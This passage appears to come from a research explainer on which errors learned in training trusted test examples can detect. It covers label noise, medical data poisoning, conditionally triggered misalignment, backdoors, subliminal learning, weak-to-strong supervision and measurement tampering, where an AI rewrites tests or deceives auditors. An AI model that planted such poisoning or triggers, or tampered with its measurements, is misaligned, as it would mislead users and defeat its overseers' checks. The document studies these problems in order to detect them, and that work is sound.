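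## Which learned errors do known-outcome examples catch, and which do they miss?

Known-outcome examples are good at catching errors that a model makes across a whole category of inputs. They usually miss a single false fact, and they miss behaviour that depends on a condition unless an example happens to meet that condition. Which errors they catch depends on their coverage, which is the share of inputs they resemble closely enough to test, out of all those on which the model could have learned an error. The same 300 examples might cover most of the work of a model that judges proof steps and almost none of what people ask a chatbot.

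Learned errors differ mainly in how far they spread:

| What the model learned | Where it goes wrong | Does it fail randomly chosen known-outcome examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Anywhere, slightly more often than before | Only if the noise is heavy |
| A systematic mistake | Across one category | Yes, if enough of them fall in the category |
| One false fact | On questions that depend on the fact | Almost never |
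| Conditional behaviour | On inputs with a particular feature | Not unless they have the feature |
| A trait carried by correct data | In subjects the training data never mentions | Not if they resemble the training data |

### Random noise and systematic mistakes

A model often learns no error for known-outcome examples to catch when a modest share of its training labels are randomly wrong, because the wrong labels contradict one another and the correct answer remains the most common. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this with a model that sorts messages, for instance by choosing the department for a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled. Then they replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, trained again, and tested each version on 1,065 new messages with unaltered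 labels.

They used two kinds of wrong label. A random one could be any other option. A systematic one was always the option that clean models most often confused with the right answer, so that login problems, for example, became password problems. The last column below applies the earlier formula for paired comparisons, with the clean model as the control. It gives the number of known-outcome examples needed for an 80% chance of detecting the damage:

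| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | – | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% | over 100,000 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 6.4% | 3.0% | about 500 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 11.9% | 3.2% | about 120 |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% | 10.0% | 2.6% | about 140 |

Random noise of 10% may do no damage. The noisy model's decisions differed from the clean model's on 8.1% of the messages, but two clean models trained with different random seeds differed on 9.5%. Each noisy row comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

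Label noise changed the model's confidence before it changed its answers. The average probability that a model trained on clean data gave its chosen option was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy, while with 10% random noise it was 4.6 points lower. A developer who records margins could therefore notice noise that leaves accuracy unchanged. However, part of the shift may have occurred because the training program set the model's confidence scale using a sample of the same mislabelled data.

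Systematic errors did more than twice as much harm as random ones at the same rate. Khan and Misri point out that their systematic labels were both consistent with one another and plausible as mistakes. They did not test these two properties separately. A simpler classifier, trained on the same data using word and letter patterns, lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% systematic ones, even though most labels were still correct.

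Real labelling mistakes seem to be partly systematic. When Khan and Misri had a second AI model label the test messages, it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the option the experiment had used as the systematic error.

Such mistakes are also harder to find by inspecting the labels. When 19.7% of the labels in the 100-class photograph collection were randomly wrong, Li and colleagues' label-swap audit flagged about 19% of all labels. When human annotators had got 41.3% wrong, it still flagged only about 19%. Known-outcome examples don't have this weakness. If most of the labels in a category contain the mistake, the model will fail the known-outcome examples in that category, as with the proof steps that exchange two limits.

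An ordinary test set can hide a systematic mistake for years. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a case from the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Standard systems had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers had a leading language model relabel the training texts, then retrained three of these systems without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that hadn't been relabelled. Many labels in the usual test data were also wrong, so a poor score could come from a flaw in the system, its training data, or the test answers. Known answers from an independent source would have distinguished flaws in the test answers from the other two.

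### How much incorrect data does it take?

Developers would like to know what share of bad training data a model can tolerate. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for a threshold by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 answers at a time in coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers incorrect. The incorrect answers were spread across the whole subject, which makes this a broad error. Another AI model then graded each fine-tuned model on 100 new questions from the same subject. These are the numbers of answers that it rated poor or dangerous when the bad training answers were obviously wrong:

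| Incorrect training answers | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

In the paper's table, performance barely changes with up to 25% incorrect data, drops somewhat at 50%, and drops most beyond that. This is roughly what one would expect if the model gives whichever kind of answer was more common in its training data. The results section agrees with the table and calls the effect of 10–25% incorrect data insignificant, but the abstract says the same amounts dramatically degrade performance in the subject.

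The abstract may refer to a different measure, the number of answers rated excellent. That number fell sharply, from 89 to 16 in finance and from 92 to 42 in health, with only 10% of the training answers incorrect. But in finance it was 16 at 10% incorrect, 14 at 25% and 17 at 50%. If incorrect answers had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. A more likely cause is fine-tuning itself, which may have taught the model a plainer style of answer. A control model fine-tuned on only correct answers would show which explanation is right, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't train one.

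Their results on moral alignment don't support a threshold between 10% and 25% either. They asked the finance models questions unrelated to finance. When 90% of the training answers were obviously wrong, 22.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 9.5% at 75% and none at 50% or below. The coding models gave no harmful replies at any level. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment scores began to rise at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They add that these figures aren't a lower limit, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller amounts of bad data. The individual numbers from Ouyang and colleagues need some caution because their tables contain obvious faults, such as alignment scores of 0% for models whose answers were nearly all rated good.

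There is probably no general threshold, because a percentage of the whole data set doesn't show where the errors are. Khan and Misri's model was little affected by 10% random errors, while the 2.4% in the proof-step example are enough to spoil a whole category.

### One false fact among billions of words

The same reasoning explains how a tiny amount of false text can do harm that large tests don't detect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who plants false medical articles where developers collect training text. They replaced part of The Pile, a public text collection, with misinformation about selected medical topics, then trained language models on it from scratch. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to write harmful medical statements. The corrupted models still scored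 as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the model with the 0.001% dose had 4 billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens, of which roughly one million were false. The medical benchmarks contained 6,493 questions in total, from sources such as medical licensing exams and research abstracts.

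Almost all of those questions were about other topics. Suppose one exam question in a thousand depends on the affected topic. That would be six or seven questions, and failing all of them would lower the model's score by 0.1 percentage points. A model that answers about half of 6,493 questions correctly has a chance error of about 0.6 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option but still give the false answer when it writes its own.

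Alber and colleagues found the harm by testing the topics they had corrupted. They gave the models short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and people read the completions. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions increased by 4.8%. If that means percentage points, a single question on the right topic would still usually miss the change. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, for instance, a developer would need about 540 answers each from the suspect model and a control.

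A heavier dose is much easier to detect if the question is about the right topic. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to give advice based on real patients' notes. They trained some versions on sound advice and others on advice that discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous combinations of drugs. MedQA, in the table below, is one of the exam-question sets that Alber and colleagues also used:

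| Measure | Sound training advice | Harmful training advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine models: recommend vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Vaccine models: score on MedQA | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Drug models: recommend a dangerous combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Drug models: score on MedQA | 80.8% | 80.2% |

Three known-outcome questions about vaccination would almost certainly have exposed the corrupted vaccine model. If its answers were independent, it would get all three right less than 1% of the time.

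One of Yang and colleagues' results looks like a warning, although they conclude that the benchmarks were little affected. On MedMCQA, a set of 4,183 medical entrance-exam questions, the corrupted vaccine model scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart 73.6%. That gap is nearly four times the chance error expected from the choice of questions. A developer with a control run could have seen that something was wrong, but not that it concerned vaccines. The drop appeared because the model had been fine-tuned only on harmful answers. Alber and colleagues saw no such drop when false text made up one token in 100,000.

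A developer can also check claims as they come up in use, which avoids having to guess which topics to test. Alber and colleagues built a filter that extracts medical claims from a model's output and looks them up in a database of 416,302 known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. Like a test built from known answers, the filter can confirm only what somebody has recorded.

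Attempts to repair the models were less successful. Instructing the model to follow the best medical evidence or giving it a relevant research abstract to read first didn't significantly reduce its harmful answers. Further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers didn't either, though the researchers tried this on a model trained on more misinformation. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so a chatbot might respond better.

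### Behaviour that depends on a condition

A model can also behave normally except when its input has a particular feature, such as a phrase, a format or a subject. Its accuracy on ordinary tests can then stay normal, because ordinary test questions lack the feature. Adding more known-outcome examples without the feature provides no more evidence about how the model behaves when the feature is present.

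This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a common remedy for bad training data, diluting it with good data. Narrow bad examples can cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and dilution had seemed to prevent this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish.

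The model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions used to test for misalignment, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers then rewrote the eight questions to involve fish or the sea, and they highlight results for three of them. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 4.3% when a question about how to make a quick buck specified the maritime industry, from 0% to 8.7% when a user bored on a road trip was instead bored on a fishing trip, and from 0% to 1.4% when a question about dinner party guests specified a seafood dinner.

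Dilution with less similar data left a larger gap. The researchers mixed insecure computer code, which had caused misalignment in earlier work, with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the general questions, and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like template, the rates were far higher:

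| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The margin formula may explain why dilution works so poorly here, since only the share of bad examples among similar inputs matters. Adding harmless meat and vegetable recipes lowers the overall share of bad recipes, but every fish recipe in the training data is still poisonous. Likewise, friendly conversations don't contradict insecure code. Wang and colleagues diluted their insecure code with correct code, which does contradict it, and saw misalignment only at 75%. But they tested with general questions, so their models may also have had conditional problems.

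Tests may also miss errors that remain after a repair. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment from a model by training it on a little over a hundred examples of correct code. Their test questions covered topics such as health, money and power, so they can't show whether the behaviour would return in prompts that look like code. Dubiński and colleagues repaired a similar model with 10,000 good conversations. Its misalignment on general questions fell almost to zero, but with the code-like template it was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

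The condition that triggers a learned error needn't look suspicious. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models to write insecure code when asked for it for teaching purposes. The models seemed well behaved until the researchers added a similar teaching explanation to ordinary questions, and then an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Control models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the explanation, so the explanation alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

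Even under the right condition, misaligned answers may be rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a developer would need about 33 answers to the fishing-trip question, 213 to the seafood-dinner question, and about 730 from the repaired code model. Dubiński and colleagues found that, for some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then declined, so a question that reveals misalignment in one model may not reveal it in another trained on a larger share of bad data.

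If someone deliberately hides the condition that triggers an error, there may be no test that finds it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that nobody can detect by examining its answers.

### Traits carried by correct data

A model can learn unwanted behaviour from data that contains no errors. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model trained only on number sequences written by a teacher model picks up the teacher's preferences. If the teacher loves owls, for example, the student mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. Known-outcome examples made from number sequences can't reveal this, because the student continues the sequences properly. The developer would have to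 ask the student about animals and compare its answers with a control model's.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained the whole network instead of a small add-on, as most experiments had. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a stronger version of the effect that doesn't need the add-on method. If the trait does depend on the system prompt, a developer who asks the right question under a different prompt could still miss most of it.

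Fine-tuning on good data can also make a model misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on well-behaved examples from one area and tested them in a related one. Misaligned answers became more common in the related area for every model and every pair of areas they tried. The effect was narrow enough that general tests of alignment could miss it. To catch it, known-outcome examples would have to come from the related area, where the newly learned behaviour is no longer appropriate.

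### Choosing examples for suspected topics

The most direct way to address these limits is to write known-outcome examples about the topics and conditions that seem most at risk. With a few questions per topic, this turns a one-in-a-thousand chance of testing the affected topic into a certainty, provided that topic is among those chosen, and it is difficult to decide which ones to suspect.

Alber and colleagues divided The Pile, a collection of training data, into sources with serious quality control, such as peer-reviewed medical papers, and sources to which almost anyone can contribute, such as web pages and video subtitles. Most mentions of medical concepts came from the controlled sources, but web pages still supplied a significant share. Rare topics deserve particular attention because, by the margin formula, a false claim needs fewer copies to prevail when there are few true statements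 to outweigh it. The names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms in the collection.

A developer can test for conditional behaviour with paired questions like those of Dubiński and colleagues, asking each known-outcome question once in plain form and once altered to resemble part of the training data. If the model passes the plain version and fails the other, the resemblance probably caused the failure. A developer can generate many altered versions automatically, each with a different subject, format or system prompt.

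Known-outcome examples catch accidental errors better than errors planted by an attacker, who can read a published list of test questions and choose a topic that isn't on it.

### Records of where data came from

Records of data sources let a developer trace a failure back to the data that caused it. If a model fails three questions about one medicine, the developer can look up which documents mention the medicine, who supplied them and what else came from the same source. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, recommends that AI companies record all training data in a form that nobody can secretly alter. This would make it harder to slip in unrecorded data. The company could also filter the data before training, or use the records later to decide what to test.

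A record can also help when the data looks harmless. A reader will find nothing wrong with the number sequences in a subliminal-learning experiment, but the record shows which model wrote them. Forethought suggests extra caution with data that a company generates partway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to design innocent-looking data for it.

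A statement can be false even when we know who supplied it. Reputable sources contain errors, and Alber and colleagues note that someone could vandalise a Wikipedia article just before a developer copies it. Records of who supplied each label would do little to help find the mislabelled proof steps, because the same labeller marked all 10,000 and the mistakes are confined to one subject.

### Audits of the finished model

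Auditors look for problems in the trained model itself, by having varied conversations with it or examining its internal activity. They can find behaviour that nobody wrote a test question for. For example, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for internal features without the questions already known to provoke misalignment, looking only for features that had become more active on the training data. The "toxic persona" feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100 out of 2.1 million. A person reading those 100 might well have become suspicious, but the researchers don't know whether they could have confirmed what the features do without a known misbehaviour to test them on.

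The network's weights can also contain signs of harmful training data. Yang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 50% or 100% harmful advice had larger extreme values in their added weights than a model fine-tuned on sound advice. A developer would need a clean model for comparison, and couldn't tell from the difference which advice is harmful.

The Forethought note says today's behavioural tests could probably catch a model with a secret loyalty to some person or group, but predicts that this will get harder as models become better at hiding things. It considers audits without data records a temporary measure that will eventually be insufficient. One reason is that an attacker who can run the audit privately can keep adjusting the poisoned data until the model passes, so companies may have to keep some details of their audits secret even from their own staff.

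## What if the right answer is known only for the easy cases?

If developers know the right answers only for easy cases, known-outcome examples can miss the errors that matter most. People can usually be certain of an answer when it is easy to check, but labellers make most of their mistakes where checking is hard. A model that has learned to predict the labeller's answers will do as well on the easy cases as one that has learned to give the right answers. To tell the two apart, a developer needs at least a few cases where the labeller is wrong and someone has established the right answer.

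### Two models that agree on every checkable step

Suppose a proof checker, a program that verifies formal logic, can settle 8,000 of the 10,000 proof steps. The other 2,000 are too long or too informal for it. They include all 400 steps that exchange two limits, and the labeller is wrong on 60% of those. The developer wants to be certain of the answers, so she draws all 300 known-outcome examples from the kinds of step the program can settle.

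One model might learn which steps are valid, and another might learn which verdict the labeller would probably give. The labeller is always right about the checkable steps, so both models learn the same verdicts there, and each gets about 9 of the 300 examples wrong through ordinary mistakes. But the model that imitates the labeller misjudges every exchange of limits, and these make up one in five of the hard steps.

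The developer has no chance of catching the error, however many examples they use, because it doesn't affect any of the inputs the examples come from. A developer who thought the two models equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, because both had the same chance of passing.

This problem resembles conditional errors, such as the bad advice that appeared only when a question mentioned fish. A developer who suspects that mentioning fish triggers the error can easily write questions about fish. But if the error appears only when nobody can check the answer, the developer can write the questions but can't grade the replies.

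### Will the model learn the truth or the labeller?

Optimists point out that developers rarely train a model from scratch. A language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics probably represents whether a step is valid, so the labels only have to teach it to report that. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) base their hopes on this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Validity also looks like a simpler rule to learn than the labeller's judgements, since predicting those requires representing both which steps are valid and where the labeller goes wrong.

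However, the training data favour the imitator. On the 400 bad steps, a model that gives every true verdict a probability of 97% has an average cross-entropy loss of about 2.12, while the imitator, which matches the frequencies of the labels, has a loss of 0.67. Over all 400 steps, the imitator's total loss is lower by about 577 units, or 830 bits. If training picked whichever rule gave the shortest combined description of the rule and the labels, the model would adopt the labeller's exception whenever describing it took fewer than 830 bits, which is roughly a hundred characters of plain text. This idealisation fits neural networks only loosely. "Usually reverse the verdict when two limits change places" is easily short enough. For a category of 40 steps the limit falls to about ten characters, so the size of the category may matter even though it cancels out of the margin formula.

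A false rule can also be simpler than the true one. A labeller who accepted every exchange of limits would follow a much simpler rule than the mathematical one, which allows the exchange only under certain conditions. Krestnikov's language models lost their preference for right solutions once the wrong ones followed a single false rule, which also suggests that consistent errors are easy to learn.

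Burns and colleagues take the pessimistic argument seriously. They note that with unlimited data, a model trained simply to fit a supervisor's labels should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, because those models learn from human writing. This would make a human labeller's mistakes easier to copy.

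### When a weak model supervises a strong one

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the question by letting a small model play the part of the unreliable labeller. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. For each task they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call its ceiling. Their measure is

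share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
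|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss term that favours confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the replies first, without the preferences: about 10 to 20 points more |

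Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they still copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

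Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but also the least likely to carry over to human labellers. The students had been pretrained to predict human writing, but not the answers of small models. That writing probably also included many of the questions, or similar ones, with good answers. Burns and colleagues list both points as reasons their results could be too optimistic.

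The copying also grew during training. Where the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked, as measured against the correct answers, recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language questions than training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels recovered only about 5 points more. Burns and colleagues call the use of correct answers "cheating", because a real supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have them. A developer with known-outcome examples from the hard cases would have correct answers for those examples, and could see the decline as it happened. In the proof-step example, accuracy on the 300 easy examples wouldn't decline.

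Correct answers were also useful for repair. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained student models on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same classifier on a model without the weak training and 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on flawed labels seems to have made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal activity. But the correct labels came from the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether correct labels for only the easy cases would have been enough.

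### From easy questions to hard ones

If developers can get trusted answers only for easy questions, they could train a model on those alone and hope that it applies what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions could prepare a model for hard ones almost as well as training on hard ones, but more recent results are less encouraging.

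Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. That rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. The researchers estimated every model's ability and every question's difficulty together, then divided each of six test collections into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

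Training helped most on groups of questions about as hard as the ones used for training. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training. On a broad collection of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups but much less well on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. There was almost no transfer across difficulty levels in a collection of science questions, and a moderate amount in school mathematics, but only for one of the two families of models.

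All of these models trained on the collections' own answers, so the experiment does not examine errors learned in training. But it does raise doubt that trusted answers to easy cases will correct what a model has learned about hard ones. It also makes a good score on easy questions weaker evidence of performance on hard ones.

Kordi and colleagues also found that what people consider hard has little to do with what is hard for models. School grade and question length mostly had weak correlations with the difficulty scores. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in one mathematics collection and −0.08 in another. Developers may therefore be able to use questions that are easy for people to check but hard for the model. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Known-outcome examples of this kind test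 more than questions that are easy both for people to check and for the model to answer, but they still can't expose a labeller's mistakes if the labeller gets that kind of question right.

Training on easy cases can also teach a model, or a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activity), to rely on the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a language model using labels for easy cases or no labels. For one method, they trained a truth probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of school mathematics problems.

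The researchers gave each problem one right and one wrong solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The more noticeable the feature was to the model, the more often the methods seemed to detect it instead of the truth.

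A second experiment used politicians' statements, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. A developer who had tested such a method only on comparisons of numbers would have had no warning of this problem, because those comparisons don't involve politics.

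The easy-label probe had one clear success, on a task that involved ranking harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The unlabelled training data contained few malicious sequences or none. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no method that learned from the unlabelled data exceeded 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 67%. Whether easy labels carry over to hard cases thus depends on the model as well as the task, and developers can't tell whether they do without some known answers for hard cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed for this reason. Their experiments used prompts and probes and did not retrain the models, so they don't establish what fine-tuning would do.

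Doing without labels doesn't remove the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that finds labels by making a model's own judgments fit together. It did well on a task where people were poor judges. Five annotators gave labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on test examples. But the method failed when the researchers built a set of poem comparisons in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It had no way to discover this preference, because it can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

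### When the measurements themselves mislead

Some hard cases come with several measurements, which can all be wrong at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced data sets for cases where an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work. For example, a coding system might rewrite its tests so that they pass.

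Each data set has a trusted part and an untrusted part. In the trusted part, every measurement is correct. The untrusted part also contains fake positives, where all the measurements indicate success but the real outcome is a failure. In practice, the trusted part might come from early in training, when the system only imitates human demonstrations and people understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. Later, when the system has found its own ways to score well, people may not understand its actions and so can't tell which successes are real.

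The trusted part contains no examples of tampering because people cannot reliably recognise it. If people could, they would label it and train a detector in the usual way. The developer therefore knows the right answers only for the cases in which the measurements work.

The simplest data set consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed list includes a diamond. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock is in its place and other code has replaced the functions that report shine and contents. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates, for actions that never lead to tampering, and 76 harder ones. They built the 5,000 trusted programs from only the easy templates and the 20,000 untrusted ones from both kinds. One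 untrusted program in ten was a fake positive.

Most of the detection methods begin by training a language model to predict the measurements. The hope is that it has to work out what really happened to the diamond in order to do so, and that a probe can then read this from its internal activity. The methods differ in how they train the probe:

- One trains it on the trusted cases, where the measurements and the truth agree.
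- Another looks for evidence of tampering. It learns to tell cases where the measurements contradict one another, which a failed attempt to tamper might produce, from trusted cases where they agree.
- A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- A fourth first removes the part of the internal activity that shows whether all the measurements are positive, then trains on the trusted cases.

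Another method trains the model's overall verdict with some untrusted cases left out, and uses no separate probe. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the true answers.

| Data set | Trusted cases | Fake positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Programs with simple actions | Code imitates a diamond | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
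| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Stories in simple language | The AI plans to fool an auditor | Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Texts edited under a limited set of conditions | Other edits produce the same features | Looking for evidence of tampering helped, but fell well short of the probe trained on true answers |
| Function correctness | Functions of at most four lines | A wrong function passes all its tests | No method beat the simple ones |

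Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. In one passage they write that the best methods fall well short of the probe trained on true answers, and in others that these methods almost match it.

The most instructive failure came from probes trained on the trusted stories. They scored significantly below 50%, so they usually ranked fake successes above real ones. Some feature that correlated with success in the easy stories correlated with deception in the hard ones. Such a probe would pass every test made from easy stories but do worse than chance on the hard ones.

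Roger and colleagues wrote these data sets by hand or with GPT-4, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. A system that benefited from tampering might learn to avoid leaving contradictory measurements. The diamond data have remained useful for testing new methods. In a comment on the LessWrong post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a reader replicating the work shared a trained model that predicts the diamond measurements, so others could start from it.

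### Errors that get past the reviewers

Human checking can itself move errors into the cases that people can't check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume for the sake of argument that the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything.

Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 errors that get through, 18 are subtle, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 69%. If developers then train the next system to produce work that reviewers approve of, they discourage obvious errors much more strongly than subtle ones. With each round, a larger share of the remaining errors are the kind reviewers miss.

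Some of these mistakes may be unlike any that a human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that builds a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to check the file name.

Human research contains undetected errors too, and in most fields later experiments gradually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers may not get that chance if a wrong conclusion leads them to deploy a dangerous system. Their paper argues the point without measuring how concentrated the errors are, but the argument applies to any labeller whose approval shapes the training data. It also implies that known-outcome examples become less representative as training goes on if the people who write them include only mistakes that reviewers have already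 learned to spot.

The researchers also explain why a substitute task doesn't remove the difficulty. Developers might want a system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade those experiments reliably, so developers might instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can grade. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To know whether skill at predicting results carries over to designing experiments, developers would have to grade the experiments, which they can't do reliably.

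### What makes an easy example informative

An easy known-outcome example can reveal something about a hard case if the truthful model and the imitating model would answer the easy example differently. For their answers to differ, the labeller must be wrong about that example, or at least about most examples that the model treats as similar. A developer can look for such examples by giving the known-outcome questions to the labeller without the answers. Any that the labeller gets wrong are valuable, since no number of correctly labelled examples can separate the two models.

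For the proof steps, the developer might write ten exchanges of limits short enough for the proof checker. If the labeller gets six of them wrong, the examples probably fall within the blind spot, and a model that has absorbed it should fail most or all of them. If the labeller gets all ten right, the blind spot may begin only with longer arguments, and a model's passing would be no evidence of how it handles those.

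Developers can also create the gap between easy and hard cases on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. Non-experts would label the training data, and experts would supply the known answers. Researchers could then measure how much of the non-experts' error a model learns and whether easy examples would have predicted it. The result would still be about non-experts' mistakes, and experts may make different ones.

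If expert time is the limit, it makes sense to spend it on cases where plausible rules disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method for data that fit several rules equally well, such as pictures in which every waterbird is in front of water. A model could learn to recognise the bird or the background, and the labelled pictures can't show which it has learned. The method trains a small set of classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled pictures, then uses a few extra labels to choose among them. Applied to the proof steps, it might produce one model that accepts an exchange of limits and one that rejects it. An expert could settle three such steps over several days, and those three answers could separate the two models when 300 easy examples had failed to. This works only if one of the trained models has learned the right rule.

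### Partial answers from specialists

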